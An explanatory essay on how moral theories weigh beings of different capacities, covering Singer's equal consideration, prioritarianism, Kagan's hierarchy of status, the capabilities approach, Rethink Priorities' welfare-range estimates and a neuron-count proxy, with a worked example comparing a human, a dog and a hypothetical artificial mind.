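# How Moral Theories Weigh Beings of Different Capacities: Equal Consideration, Priority to the Worse Off, Capabilities and Degrees of Moral Status

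## What is being weighed, and where capacity can enter

Moral philosophers and, more recently, economists have tried to work out how to compare the interests of very different beings. People, dogs, hens and perhaps some artificial minds differ in what they can feel, understand and plan, and in how good or bad their lives can get. An ethical theory that covers all of them needs a way to turn those differences into weights, or a reason to ignore them. Serious work on this problem began only about half a century ago. Shelly Kagan recalls in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that before then, philosophers who mentioned animals at all mostly admitted only that cruelty to them is wrong.

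Some moral theories count equal interests equally, whoever has them. Others give extra weight to those who are worse off, rank beings by moral status, or focus on whether each being can live the kind of life that suits it. The disagreement is partly about values and partly due to people using the phrase "counts for more" to make different claims.

### How a human can count for more than a dog

Suppose a man and a dog both walk in pain, and a donor can pay for a hip operation for only one of them. Most people would probably choose the man and say that he counts for more.

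They may mean that he has more to gain. Because of his bad hip, he might lose his job and his retirement plans as well as his comfort, while the dog loses its walks. Someone can think this without valuing human welfare above canine welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* contains a parallel case, a choice between saving a human and saving a rabbit from death. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is not very bad for most animals but very bad for an ordinary adult human. If they are right, the reason to save the human is much stronger even if the human and the rabbit have the same status, so a strong reason to help someone is poor evidence of high status.

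They may mean instead that each unit of the man's welfare weighs more. If the two operations would relieve the same amount of suffering, anyone who still favours the man because of the kind of being he is gives each unit of his welfare more weight. In his review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Jeff Sebo accepts that a human may deserve preference over a mouse for having more well-being at stake, but he rejects giving the human's well-being extra weight as well.

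Or they may mean that the man has claims of another kind. Suppose surgeons could kill him and use his organs to save five patients. Most people think he has a right not to be killed, which the surgeons must respect even though killing him would save more people. Some of the same people might accept killing one dog to save five dogs. The size of the gain does not explain that difference. Kagan mentions several possibilities: people may have rights that animals lack, or stronger rights, or interests that count for more. The philosopher Timmer similarly sorts degrees of moral status by which of a being's rights and interests matter and how strong the reasons are for protecting them. One could hold, for instance, that there is a moral presumption against hurting a chicken but not against killing it painlessly.

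*Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people judged beings partly by their ability to think and partly by their species. The two usually go together, but humans with advanced dementia or severe cognitive disability have less ability to think than is typical of their species. Most of the theories discussed here appeal to what a being can feel and do. Kagan accordingly uses "person" for any being with advanced agency, meaning roughly self-awareness and the ability to act on reasons, so a dog with these abilities would be a person.

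### The basic terms

*Welfare* means how well or badly a life goes, over the whole life unless a passage concerns a single moment. What welfare consists in is disputed. In a review of 73 publications, *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) distinguish three accounts: hedonism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter; accounts based on preferences; and accounts based on a list of objective goods. The choice of account can affect a comparison between beings before any weighing starts. They report an objection from the economists Fleurbaey and Leppanen, who think hedonism is partly anthropocentric because mental states matter a great deal to humans and may matter less to other species.

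*Capacity for welfare*, or welfare range, is the span between the worst and the best welfare a being can have in realistic circumstances. A caged dog still has a dog's capacity for welfare, however badly its life goes. An imaginary drug that kept dogs in ecstasy for decades would not increase real dogs' capacity, because the circumstances are unrealistic. *Mental capacities* are what a being can feel, think, plan and value. They are distinct from capacity for welfare but plausibly affect it, since an animal that cannot think about next year can neither dread it nor look forward to it. Some theories also use mental capacities to determine moral status.

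A being has *moral standing* if it counts for its own sake. According to Sebo, Kagan thinks that either sentience (the ability to feel pleasure and pain) or agency (the ability to set and pursue goals) is enough for standing. *Moral status* is the way in which, or the degree to which, a being with standing counts, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "moral standing" as another name for moral status. *Moral weight* is how much one more unit of a being's welfare adds to the value of an outcome.

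### Three beings and one budget

The numbers in the following case are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what real dogs or machines are like. The welfare of all three beings is measured on a common scale, and the artificial mind is assumed to be sentient. A fixed budget can help only one of them.

| | Best realistic welfare | Welfare now | Gain from the budget | Welfare afterwards |
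|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 60 | +4 | 64 |
| Dog | 20 | 16 | +4 | 20 |
| Artificial mind | 1,000 | 500 | +40 | 540 |

The human and the dog gain the same amount, but that amount is a fifth of the dog's range and only a twenty-fifth of the human's. It brings the dog to the best life a dog can have. The artificial mind gains 40, which is also a twenty-fifth of its range. The dog has the least welfare of the three but is the nearest to its own ceiling, while the artificial mind is only halfway up its range and has five times as much welfare as any human could reach. It will therefore matter a good deal whether a theory is based on gains, levels of welfare or distances from the ceiling.

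The case assumes that nobody's welfare is below zero, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the being who lives it. In reality, the capacity for welfare also extends below zero, and some farmed animals may be below zero for their whole lives. Setting the floor at zero simplifies the arithmetic, because a being's capacity for welfare then equals the best welfare it can realistically have.

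### Words and numbers that are easy to confuse

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use *capability* to mean a real opportunity to do or be something. A healthy dog on a short chain has the capacity to run but lacks the capability.

The word "threshold" also has two uses. A *sufficiency threshold* is a level of welfare or capability that counts as enough. If it is set at 50 on the common scale, the human in the case is above it and the dog could never reach it. Whether a being meets a *status threshold* depends on what it can do, not on how well its life is going. All beings above the status threshold have the same moral status, however well or often they use the ability in question. A miserable philosopher can therefore be below the sufficiency threshold but far above the status threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* shows that anyone drawing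 a status threshold must argue for the property that confers status and also for how much of it is enough, since sentience and sophisticated thought both come in degrees.

A low probability of sentience differs from a low moral weight, even when the two give the same expected value. Suppose a crab has a 1% chance of being sentient and would count fully if it were, while another animal is certainly sentient but has a weight of one hundredth. An equal benefit to either has the same expected value. But helping a million of the low-weight animals certainly does as much good as helping 10,000 beings of full weight. Helping a million crabs has a 1% chance of doing as much good as helping a million beings of full weight and a 99% chance of doing none, assuming that either all crabs are sentient or none are. Research on crab nervous systems could also change the probability, whereas no experiment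 could show that a known sentient animal deserves a weight of one hundredth.

### A general formula

Many of the frameworks fit into one expression for the value V of an outcome:

V = Σ s × g(w)

Here w is a being's welfare on the common scale, g is a function that turns welfare into value, and s is a multiplier for the being's moral status. The sum runs over every being with standing. Economists call this kind of expression a social welfare function. A being's moral weight is s times the slope of g at its present level of welfare, so it can depend on both the being's moral status and how well off it is.

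A theory of welfare and the facts about a being determine w. Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, so it sets s to 1 and g(w) to w. In the case, V then rises by 4, 4 or 40. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the lower its recipient's welfare. It changes g so that value still rises with welfare, but each further unit adds less than the one before. A view with a sufficiency threshold also changes g, which rises up to the threshold and flattens beyond it.

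Disputes about status concern the multiplier s. The principle of equal consideration holds that equally large interests count equally, which corresponds to using the same s for every being with standing. Kagan calls the claim that all these beings have the same status *unitarianism*. His own view is *hierarchy*, on which s is higher for some beings than for others. On a threshold view of status, s is constant above a cutoff. These choices about s don't determine g, so a prioritarian can accept either unitarianism or hierarchy.

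Capacity can therefore enter twice, since it limits how high w can go and may also raise s. Kagan includes the capacity for well-being among the grounds of status. Suppose multipliers were proportional to capacity, so that the dog's was 0.2 and the human's 1. With g(w) equal to w, the dog's whole range would be worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the human's would be worth 100. That is a ratio of 1 to 25, whereas the difference in capacity alone gives 1 to 5. Anyone who counts capacity in both places needs to explain why this is not double counting.

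### Utility potential and moral weight

The economists Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, separate the two routes explicitly. They needed a function covering many species in order to interpret a survey of French citizens, and they call their theoretical discussion "highly simplistic and tentative". Without its complications, each animal contributes

a × g(φ × u)

to the total. The letter u stands for the animal's welfare on a standardised scale, for example from 0 to 1. The "utility potential" φ converts that figure into units that mean the same for every species. A chicken and a pig may both score 0.4, they point out, and still differ in welfare if pigs are capable of more intense experiences. In the three-being case the dog would score 0.8 with a potential of 20, which gives its welfare of 16. The human would score 0.6 with a potential of 100, and the artificial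 mind 0.5 with a potential of 1,000.

The "moral weight" a represents a political or moral choice about how much an equal change in welfare should count. When a is 0, a species does not count for its own sake, and when a is 1, its welfare counts as much as equal human welfare. Espinosa and Treich relate intermediate values to Kagan's hierarchy, although they assign weights to species, while Kagan bases status mainly on individual capacities. They admit that summing over species is somewhat arbitrary and assumes that members of a species are roughly alike. Their full function also has a factor for individual animals, which would let a society weigh a captive animal differently from a wild one. In the general formula, both that factor and a belong in s, while φ belongs in w.

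The moral weight a and the potential φ both scale a species up or down, and under total utilitarianism they are interchangeable in the arithmetic. They have different effects under a prioritarian g. If g is the square root, cutting a to a quarter cuts the animal's contribution to a quarter, whereas cutting φ to a quarter only halves it. This is because a lower potential means that the animal has less welfare, and prioritarianism gives extra weight to those who have less. A lower moral weight doesn't change the animal's welfare, so it isn't offset in this way.

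The term "moral weight" can be confusing, though, because Espinosa and Treich use it for the multiplier alone, which is narrower than the sense defined above. They also warn that the Moral Weight Project, which Fischer described in 2023, estimates welfare ranges. Its results are therefore values for φ, and using them for a would mistake an estimate of how much animals can feel for a judgment of how much their feelings matter.

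### Views that the formula leaves out

Rights do not fit well into a sum. The man's right not to be killed restricts what others may do to him, whatever the total. Giving him an enormous multiplier does not capture this, because the five patients whom his organs would save have the same multiplier, and killing him would still produce the higher total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings with full moral status have such protection against interference, and on some accounts also strong claims to aid and to fair treatment. A very large number of lives at stake may override the protection, so the formula can still be used within a theory of rights to measure how much is at stake, but the theory needs a separate rule for when that is enough to override a right. Rights do not require a hierarchy of moral status. Kagan notes that a unitarian can hold that innocent animals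 and innocent people have the same right not to be harmed.

The capabilities approach departs from the formula earlier, at w. Sen and Nussbaum ask what a being has a real opportunity to do and be in several areas of life, and more of one opportunity does not simply make up for the loss of another. For example, extra food does not make up for a dog never meeting other dogs. One could combine the areas into a single score and use that in place of w, but the score would not show which opportunity the dog lacks.

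## Equal consideration of interests and total utilitarianism

The simplest choice about moral status is to give every sentient being the same multiplier. Peter Singer made the best-known case for this in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which he rewrote as *Animal Liberation Now* (2023). Singer writes in the later book that any being's suffering must "be counted equally with the like suffering" of any other being, as far as rough comparisons are possible. The same rule applies to other interests. Because the principle covers only *like* interests, it does not settle how often a human and a mouse have equally large interests at stake.

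### Singer's argument

Singer starts from the common belief that all human beings are equal. This can't mean that they are alike, since people differ in intelligence, strength and concern for others. In an earlier version of the chapter, *All Animals Are Equal*, he adds that they even differ in their capacities for pleasure and pain. Someone could retreat to the claim that the races and the sexes have the same abilities on average, but then the case against racism and sexism would depend on genetic research. Singer wants the case to hold whatever that research finds, so he treats equality as a rule about how to treat people and not as a description of them. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

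1. All human beings deserve equal consideration of their interests, although their abilities differ.
2. So a difference in intelligence, or in any similar ability, does not justify giving someone's interests less weight.
3. Belonging to a different race or sex does not justify it either, and belonging to a different species is no better as a reason.
4. Any being that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests, and a being that can do neither has none.
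5. Therefore all sentient beings deserve equal consideration of their like interests.

Singer uses *speciesism* to mean a bias in favour of one's own species based on species alone. He also applies the word to people who give more weight to the interests of dogs than to the similar interests of pigs. The fourth premise excludes stones, since kicking one along the road makes no difference to its welfare. It includes mice because they suffer when kicked, which is enough to give them an interest in not being kicked.

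Some earlier defenders of human equality had come close to this conclusion without drawing it. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, rejects Singer's view but notes that Bernard Williams and Richard Wasserstrom had based equality largely on the human capacity to suffer. She thinks writers chose this capacity because people have it whatever their other abilities. But animals can suffer too, so anyone who bases human equality on this capacity needs a further reason to limit equality to humans.

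### Unequal treatment and unequal lives

Equal consideration often leads to different treatment. Singer writes that concern for children requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only food, space and the company of other pigs. Likewise, a slap that hurts a baby may hardly hurt a horse, which has thicker skin. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and that blow would matter just as much. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, a critic of Singer, discusses this example in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*. He suggests judging the horse's pain by how hard it tries to get away and by what it would put up with to get water when thirsty.

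Such comparisons are imprecise, but Singer doesn't think precision is needed. Even if people spared animals only when the human interests at stake were clearly much smaller, they would have to change how they farm, hunt and experiment.

Mental capacities still matter, because they can increase suffering. Suppose a cosmetics company seized people off the street for painful eye tests. The tests might hurt people and rabbits equally, but people would also dread being seized, and the victims would remember it. Carruthers reports that Singer thinks it better to use rabbits, if someone must do the tests at all, because the people would suffer more and so have larger interests at stake.

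Singer treats killing differently from pain. Someone who has been planning and working for a future goal loses the point of those efforts when she dies, and a being that cannot grasp that it has a future can't lose this. He therefore thinks it is not arbitrary to hold that the life of a self-aware being is more valuable. He applies this within the human species too. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers humans and animals alike. Unlike Kagan's hierarchy, this gradation concerns how much a being loses by dying, so in the general formula it belongs in w, and s stays the same for everyone.

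Greater capacities may not make a life more valuable. Irvin (2004), in *Capacities, Context and the Moral Status of Animals*, imagines someone who is happy with any root vegetable until she learns to tell them apart and comes to prefer parsnips. She now has an additional interest, but it will often go unsatisfied, and she may enjoy turnips less than she used to. Irvin finds it more plausible that some capacities, such as those for close relationships or for enjoying Dostoevsky, open up new satisfactions. But she argues that how much even these capacities add to a life depends on the surroundings. A human ceiling of 100 is the most a human life could contain, and a particular human's life may fall far short of it.

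### The argument from species overlap

There is a gap between Singer's first two premises. People ignore differences in intelligence when they weigh one another's interests, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is irrelevant at every level. A country can set the voting age at 18 without giving a 60-year-old more votes than a 20-year-old. Steinbock, following Kevin Donaghy, suggests that a minimal level of intelligence could likewise be a threshold for moral status.

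Singer needs the argument from species overlap, often called the argument from marginal cases, to close this gap. Whatever mental capacity someone uses to rank humans above animals, some humans have no more of it than some animals. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism as a reform movement, had already remarked that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Most babies will develop further, but some people with genetic conditions or brain damage never will. A defender of the threshold has three options: accept that these people's interests count for less, give equal weight to the interests of animals with similar capacities, or find some other relevant difference between these people and those animals.

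Singer derives a rule of thumb for painful experiments from equal consideration of interests. An experiment is acceptable on an animal only if it would be equally acceptable on an orphaned human with comparable mental capacities. The human is an orphan so that parents' distress doesn't affect the answer.

Stanley Benn responded that each being should be treated according to what is normal for its species. A human with a severe cognitive disability would then have the same priority over animals as any other human. Singer cites experiments led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola in which 66% of participants chose to help a human over a chimpanzee, even when told that the chimpanzee had more advanced mental capacities. The mental level typical of a species had no significant effect on whom participants would help. Singer admits that these findings don't refute Benn, because they concern people's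 motives, not whether their choices are right.

One could also say that being human is enough for moral status but that other beings need particular mental abilities. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reply that this may only restate the question of why species membership should be enough for humans but not for other beings.

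Other philosophers object to the comparison itself. Crary describes how, in many parts of Europe and the English-speaking world, people have compared humans with cognitive disabilities to animals in order to urge the subordination, abuse and killing of those humans. A defender of the argument can answer that it is meant to raise the protection of animals without lowering that of humans. This answer is fair for suffering but weaker for killing, because Singer's graduated view of killing lowers the value of some human lives.

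### Steinbock's reply

Steinbock agrees that an animal's pain always gives some reason not to cause it. Whether someone may pull a cat's tail does not depend on whether the cat can reason. But she denies that equal suffering must count equally. She thinks humans are entitled to a privileged position because they are responsible for what they do, can act for moral reasons and want to direct their own lives. Rats in a house, by contrast, cannot be made to understand that they are treating the family unfairly.

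She supports this by comparing two charities. People would admire one that fed hungry children without asking about their religion, but not one that fed dogs and children on a first-come, first-served basis. She might love her own dog far more than a child she doesn't know and still feel obliged to feed the child first. But the example doesn't isolate moral weight, because a starving child may suffer in more ways than a starving dog and has many more years to lose. A believer in equal consideration would therefore usually feed the child first too.

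Steinbock next challenges Singer's separation of lives from suffering. She argues that if human lives are more valuable because of what humans can do, then suffering is worse for humans because it stops them from doing it. A long illness does prevent people from working or seeing friends. But the loss of those activities is an additional harm, so the human has a larger interest at stake, and equal consideration already takes that into account. The argument gives no reason to favour the human when a pain is brief and interrupts nothing.

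She finds the overlap argument harder to answer. She doubts that anyone can find a relevant difference to justify experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of a human with less capacity for reasoning and moral responsibility. She appeals instead to a special obligation to care for disabled humans, who cannot survive without help, and to the thought "That could be me", because she could imagine having been born with a severe cognitive disability but not having been born a monkey. She concedes that her horror at such experiments on humans may not be a moral emotion, but she thinks it is not wrong to give special care to members of one's own species.

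Special care can justify doing more for disabled humans than equality requires. It doesn't show that a chimpanzee's equal pain is less bad, and if dependence creates the obligation, dogs and farm animals are also owed special care. Kagan's *modal personism* resembles the thought "That could be me" but relies on a fact about the disabled person instead of the observer's feelings. It gives beings who could have been persons a higher status than beings who could not. BioEdge (2025) reports the objection that a mature human fetus might then count for more than a severely cognitively impaired adult with similar actual capacities.

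### From equal weights to a total

Total utilitarians accept equal consideration, and they also hold that only welfare matters and that it should be summed. Because the sum includes the welfare of extra lives, their view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Singer is a utilitarian, but he deliberately does not base his argument for equal consideration on utilitarianism, and people who reject utilitarianism can accept equal consideration.

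A prioritarian can accept the principle of equal consideration on one of two readings. On the strict reading, only the size of an interest matters. A prioritarian must reject this, because she gives more value to a gain of 4 for someone at welfare level 16 than for someone at 60. But Singer's premises about race, sex, species and intelligence support a weaker reading, on which none of these may change the weight of an interest. A prioritarian can agree with that, since she keeps s equal and changes g, which gives the same extra weight to any being at 16, whatever its species.

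Tom Regan departs further from utilitarianism. He holds that all *subjects of a life*, including many animals, have equal inherent value and an equal right not to be harmed. Their lives go well or badly for them regardless of their use to others. Irvin discusses Regan's example of an overcrowded lifeboat in which everyone will drown unless someone goes overboard. Regan would throw out a dog to save the humans, because death takes fewer opportunities for satisfaction from a dog than from a human, and he would even throw out a million dogs to save one human.

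Suppose that the human would lose 50 units of lifetime welfare by drowning and each dog would lose 5. A total utilitarian would save the dogs if there were more than ten. Regan compares the human's loss with each dog's loss separately, so the number of dogs never matters. Both allow capacity to affect the size of the loss, and neither gives less weight to a unit of a dog's welfare, but they disagree about whether to add losses together.

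### The human, the dog and the artificial mind

In the three-being case, a total utilitarian is indifferent between helping the human and helping the dog, since each would gain 4. She ignores how large a share of each one's range that gain is. If the budget could help two dogs by 4 each, she would choose the dogs, because the total gain would be 8 rather than 4. Equal consideration alone doesn't require that choice, because it contains no rule for combining the interests of several beings.

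Capacity would matter if the budget were larger. The dog can gain at most 4 units before reaching its ceiling, while the human can gain up to 40, so a program that gave each of them the best life they could have would do ten times as much good for the human. But with the original budget, the artificial mind gains 40 units and takes priority over both. This raises the problem of the "utility monster", a being that turns resources into so much welfare that its claims outweigh everyone else's.

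Many people find it hard to believe that helping a human and helping an animal are equally good when their interests are equal. Carruthers describes a case meant to rule out hidden differences in the size of those interests. A sadist is torturing a human and several animals in his dungeon, and a rescuer can free only one of them. The human suffers no more than the animals and, being old, has no longer left to live. The pain leaves no room for other thoughts, so dread and despair don't add to the human's suffering. A utilitarian must say that, other things being equal, the rescuer may choose which one to free at random. Carruthers thinks it would be unforgivable not to free the human, and that people hold this belief firmly enough to reject any theory that conflicts with it.

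Utilitarians reply that people are naturally partial to their own group, and that many slave owners would have found it just as hard to believe that the interests of slaves counted equally. Carruthers answers that slavery relied on false beliefs about the abilities of the people enslaved, whereas someone can favour humans over animals without any false beliefs about animals. But Singer's point was that slavery would have been wrong even if those beliefs had been true. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, himself a slaveholder, who wrote that whatever talents black people had were "no measure of their rights". The slavery comparison shows that a strong intuition can be a prejudice, but not that this one is, so the dungeon case still counts against the view.

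### Who is already badly off

A total utilitarian looks at how much each being would gain and ignores how much welfare it already has. Suppose two humans would each gain 4 units of welfare from the same treatment, and one is at 16 and the other at 60. A total utilitarian is again indifferent between helping one and helping the other, but many people would help the one at 16.

Utilitarians often point out that maximising total welfare tends to favour people who have little, because money, food and medicine usually do more for them. That doesn't help here, because the 4 units are the final gain in welfare and already include this effect. A utilitarian can still say that people are bad at imagining equal gains in welfare and think of equal amounts of money instead. This may explain some of the intuition that the worse-off person should come first, but those who still hold it on reflection have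 a reason to reject the unweighted sum.

They have no reason to reject equal consideration in its weaker sense, because the objection is to g, not to s. Giving extra weight on the basis of lower welfare alone also doesn't help those who wanted a reason to prefer the human to the dog. The dog's welfare is 16 and the human's is 60, so the extra weight breaks the tie in the dog's favour.

### Which interests are equal

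Applying Singer's principle requires first deciding which interests are equal. Critics such as Federico Zuolo argue that this decision already requires a view about moral status. The objection looks weak for pains of similar intensity. An observer comparing the horse's pain with the baby's needs evidence of how much each is suffering, but doesn't need to know which has the higher status.

It is more convincing for other interests. Steinbock claims that slavery affronts a human's dignity even if the slave is well treated, and that this cannot be true of a horse or a cow. This difference could belong in w, because the human has a large interest in self-respect which the horse lacks, or in s, because the human's capacity for self-respect gives all of his interests more weight. Two people might agree on every fact about the slave and the horse and still disagree about where it belongs. Singer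 needs a theory of welfare that settles how large the interest in self-respect is without relying on the human's supposed dignity.

Carruthers questions the premise that intelligence is irrelevant. He argues that relevance depends on a point of view. For example, who wins a tennis match is relevant to a spectator who has placed a bet, but not to one who just likes good tennis. Intelligence is irrelevant to an impartial observer who sympathises equally with every being that can suffer. But Carruthers is a contractualist, who understands morality as the rules that rational agents could reasonably agree to. Such agents would insist on equal consideration for one another, and they qualify to take part in the agreement by being rational agents.

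If he is right, Singer's argument depends more on a utilitarian outlook than Singer intended, and a contractualist can consistently reject it. Contractualists still have to deal with species overlap, since babies and some disabled adults are not rational agents. Carruthers would still give all humans direct moral rights. He argues that excluding some of them would risk a slippery slope, threaten social stability and undermine people's natural sympathy for human suffering, which makes a baby's rights depend partly on how denying them would affect other people.

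## How capacity for welfare is estimated across species

In the three-being case, the human and the dog gain the same amount only because the dog's realistic maximum welfare is 20. The budget raises the dog's welfare by a fifth of its range, a gain of 4. If the maximum were 50, the same improvement would be a gain of 10, and a total utilitarian would help the dog. If it were 5, the gain would be 1, and she would help the human. A prioritarian also needs to know the maximum, because it affects how well off the dog already is. Regan needs a similar estimate to compare what a dog and a human would lose by drowning. Even someone who gives the human a higher moral status has to know how much welfare that status multiplies.

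### Why nobody can measure it directly

Animal welfare scientists have tools for telling whether one hen is doing better than another, but they designed them for comparisons within a species. Many of the tools also produce grades instead of quantities. Fischer describes a scheme that sorts aggregate scores into "excellent", "enhanced", "acceptable" and "not classified", with no defined distance between the grades. This may be enough to decide whether a farm needs to change something, but nobody can subtract one grade from another to measure an animal's loss and compare it with a human's.

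Researchers cannot observe an animal's feelings directly, as Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges, so they infer them from behaviour, physiology, responses to painkillers and evolutionary reasoning. Browning's *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why this evidence cannot by itself settle comparisons between animals. Suppose a pig's stress hormones rise twice as much as a hen's after similar injuries. The pig may feel twice as bad, or the two may feel equally bad while pigs produce more of the hormones. The measurements fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires a further assumption about how alike the two animals are.

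One could instead ask people how many animals they would trade for one human. The answers vary enormously in the surveys collected in *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In a survey of 50 people by the blogger Scott Alexander, the median respondent valued one human life as much as 500 chickens. In a larger replication, the number was 25. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people, whose answers ranged from valuing animals the same as humans to valuing them quadrillions of times less. The answers are also hard to interpret, because someone who says "500 chickens" may think that chickens feel very little, or that their feelings matter very little.

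Kagan would not give up even one day as a person for an extra lifetime as a fly. Since a human life lasts more than 28,000 days, he concludes that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. But this ratio compares whole lives, and if a fly lives for a month, a human lives about 950 times as long. The ratio is therefore consistent with a fly having almost a tenth of a person's welfare at any given moment.

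### The Moral Weight Project

Rethink Priorities began the Moral Weight Project in 2021 to estimate how capacity for welfare differs across species. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project and published its main results in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), which compares 11 farmed species with humans.

Rethink Priorities assumed hedonism, so it treated a species' welfare range as the difference between the most intense suffering and the most intense pleasure its members can feel. For humans, however, it set the top of the range at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably below the greatest pleasure a human can feel.

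No instrument measures the intensity of feelings, so the team considered why pleasure and pain might have evolved. They may help an animal notice threats and opportunities, rank its options on a single scale, or learn. On each of these theories, the intensity of an animal's feelings could be linked to the complexity of its thinking, decisions or emotions. The team therefore searched the scientific literature for traits that might indicate such complexity. These include parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which involves suppressing a response that used to bring a reward and switching to another.

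The resulting *Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits and has many gaps. Researchers have rarely shown that an animal lacks a trait, and they know the least about traits involving emotion and about most invertebrates. The team treated missing data as evidence that an animal differs more from humans, so the gaps tend to lower the estimates for little-studied animals.

Rethink Priorities then used several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) describes a simple additive model, in which species with more of 48 traits get wider ranges. A neurophysiological model uses the number of neurons, how densely they are packed, and how many lie in certain brain structures. Brobin also lists a model in which all species have equal ranges, but Rethink Priorities says it left that model out of the 2023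 estimates because critics could accuse it of favouring animals. The team drew random values from the remaining models many times, which produced a spread of estimates for each species.

The team then adjusted its estimates because some animals may experience more in a second than humans do. One possible sign is that a light must flicker faster to look steady to some animals than to humans. The researcher Jason Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that morally relevant differences in the rate of experience exist, and a 40% chance that flicker speed roughly tracks that rate. The team therefore applied only part of the correction that flicker speed would suggest, but some animals can still have a wider welfare range than humans on some models.

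The team also adjusted each range for the probability that the species is sentient. The median probabilities in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* are 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.42 for bees and 0.33 for carp.

### The published estimates

The 2023 estimates for five of the species, after both adjustments and with the human range set to 1, were:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
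|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

The figure for carp is low largely because carp may not be sentient. Dividing each median by the probability of sentience gives about 0.53 for a sentient pig and 0.27 for a sentient carp, which narrows the gap between the two species from almost sixfold to about twofold. These figures are rough, because dividing a median this way does not give the exact median for a sentient animal. Rethink Priorities recommends that people who disagree with its probabilities of sentience substitute their own, though it sees no good argument for going below 30% for any of the vertebrates.

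The intervals are so wide partly because the models produce different results. Without the model based on neuron counts, the 5th percentile for pigs would be 0.20 instead of 0.005. The team has more confidence in orders of magnitude than in the medians. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it puts a probability of 0.65 on humans and these vertebrates having welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another. The team finds some of the rankings implausible, such as bees having a wider welfare range than salmon, but could see no principled way to correct the scores.

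The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), presents its results as tentative and as a proof of concept. Its mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. Means and medians are not strictly comparable, but the increases over the earlier medians for carp and flies are large enough to change which animals a donor would help. In 2026 the debate was still about these two sets of figures.

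Brobin mainly criticizes the additive model, which accounts for most of the estimates. It scores traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos may both count as "social" although bonobos have far more complex social lives. It is also unclear whether every trait widens an animal's welfare range. Anxiety, for instance, might crowd out other emotions without making an animal's worst moments worse. In a reply to Brobin, Fischer accepts these limitations and calls the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He adds that scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates, while filling the gaps in research would raise them for animals such as fish and flies.

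### From a range to a benefit

Welfare ranges belong in w and are not moral weights. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that differences in capacity for welfare amount to moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions. One is unitarianism, which the project assumed without trying to prove.

The ranges also do not measure how much good a policy does. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with hens, assuming for simplicity that their range is a tenth of the human one. If human welfare ranges from −50 to 50, hen welfare then ranges from −5 to 5. In the example, a hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5, halfway between neutral and the worst state possible for a hen, and a cage-free system would raise her to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the distance from neutral to the best human state. Each year she spends in the cage-free system instead of the cage is therefore worth 0.025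 years of healthy human life, the unit health economists use.

This calculation assumes that a hen's life can be as good as it can be bad. If her range ran from −9 to 1 instead, it would still be a tenth of the human range. But moving her from half as badly off as possible (−4.5) to a quarter (−2.25) would now be a gain of 2.25, worth 0.045 healthy human years. A single ratio between two ranges therefore leaves out how far below zero an animal's welfare can fall, which is important for animals whose lives are mostly bad.

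The estimates concern feelings at a moment and leave out lifespan, so a median of 0.332 for chickens does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. If an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 lives for 10 years and a human lives for 80, the human can have 16 times as much welfare over a lifetime. Rethink Priorities calls the range multiplied by lifespan "capacity for welfare". The longer human life matters when a donor can save either the human or the animal from death, but much less when she can relieve an hour of pain in one or the other.

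### Scaling by a measurable proxy

Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, propose a simpler method for use in policy analysis. Economists often estimate people's welfare from what they consume, although consumption is an imperfect guide. Budolfson and Spears suggest treating differences between species in a similar way, and estimate total welfare W as

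W = Σ n^ψ × f × δ

Here n is a measurable proxy for how much welfare an individual can have, f is how well it is doing relative to that potential, and δ is how long it lives. The exponent ψ determines how steeply potential rises with n. The sum runs over all individuals of all species and, because it includes δ, covers their whole lives.

Budolfson and Spears illustrate this by using the number of neurons for n, which is about 86 billion for a human and 250 million for an average wild mammal. If the exponent ψ is 1, the mammal has about 0.0029 of a human's potential (250 million ÷ 86 billion). One human life-year is then worth 344 mammal life-years if both are doing equally well relative to their potential. If ψ is 2, it is worth almost 120,000. Budolfson and Spears recommend repeating an analysis with several exponents to see whether the best policy changes, and they don't choose between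 1 and 2 themselves.

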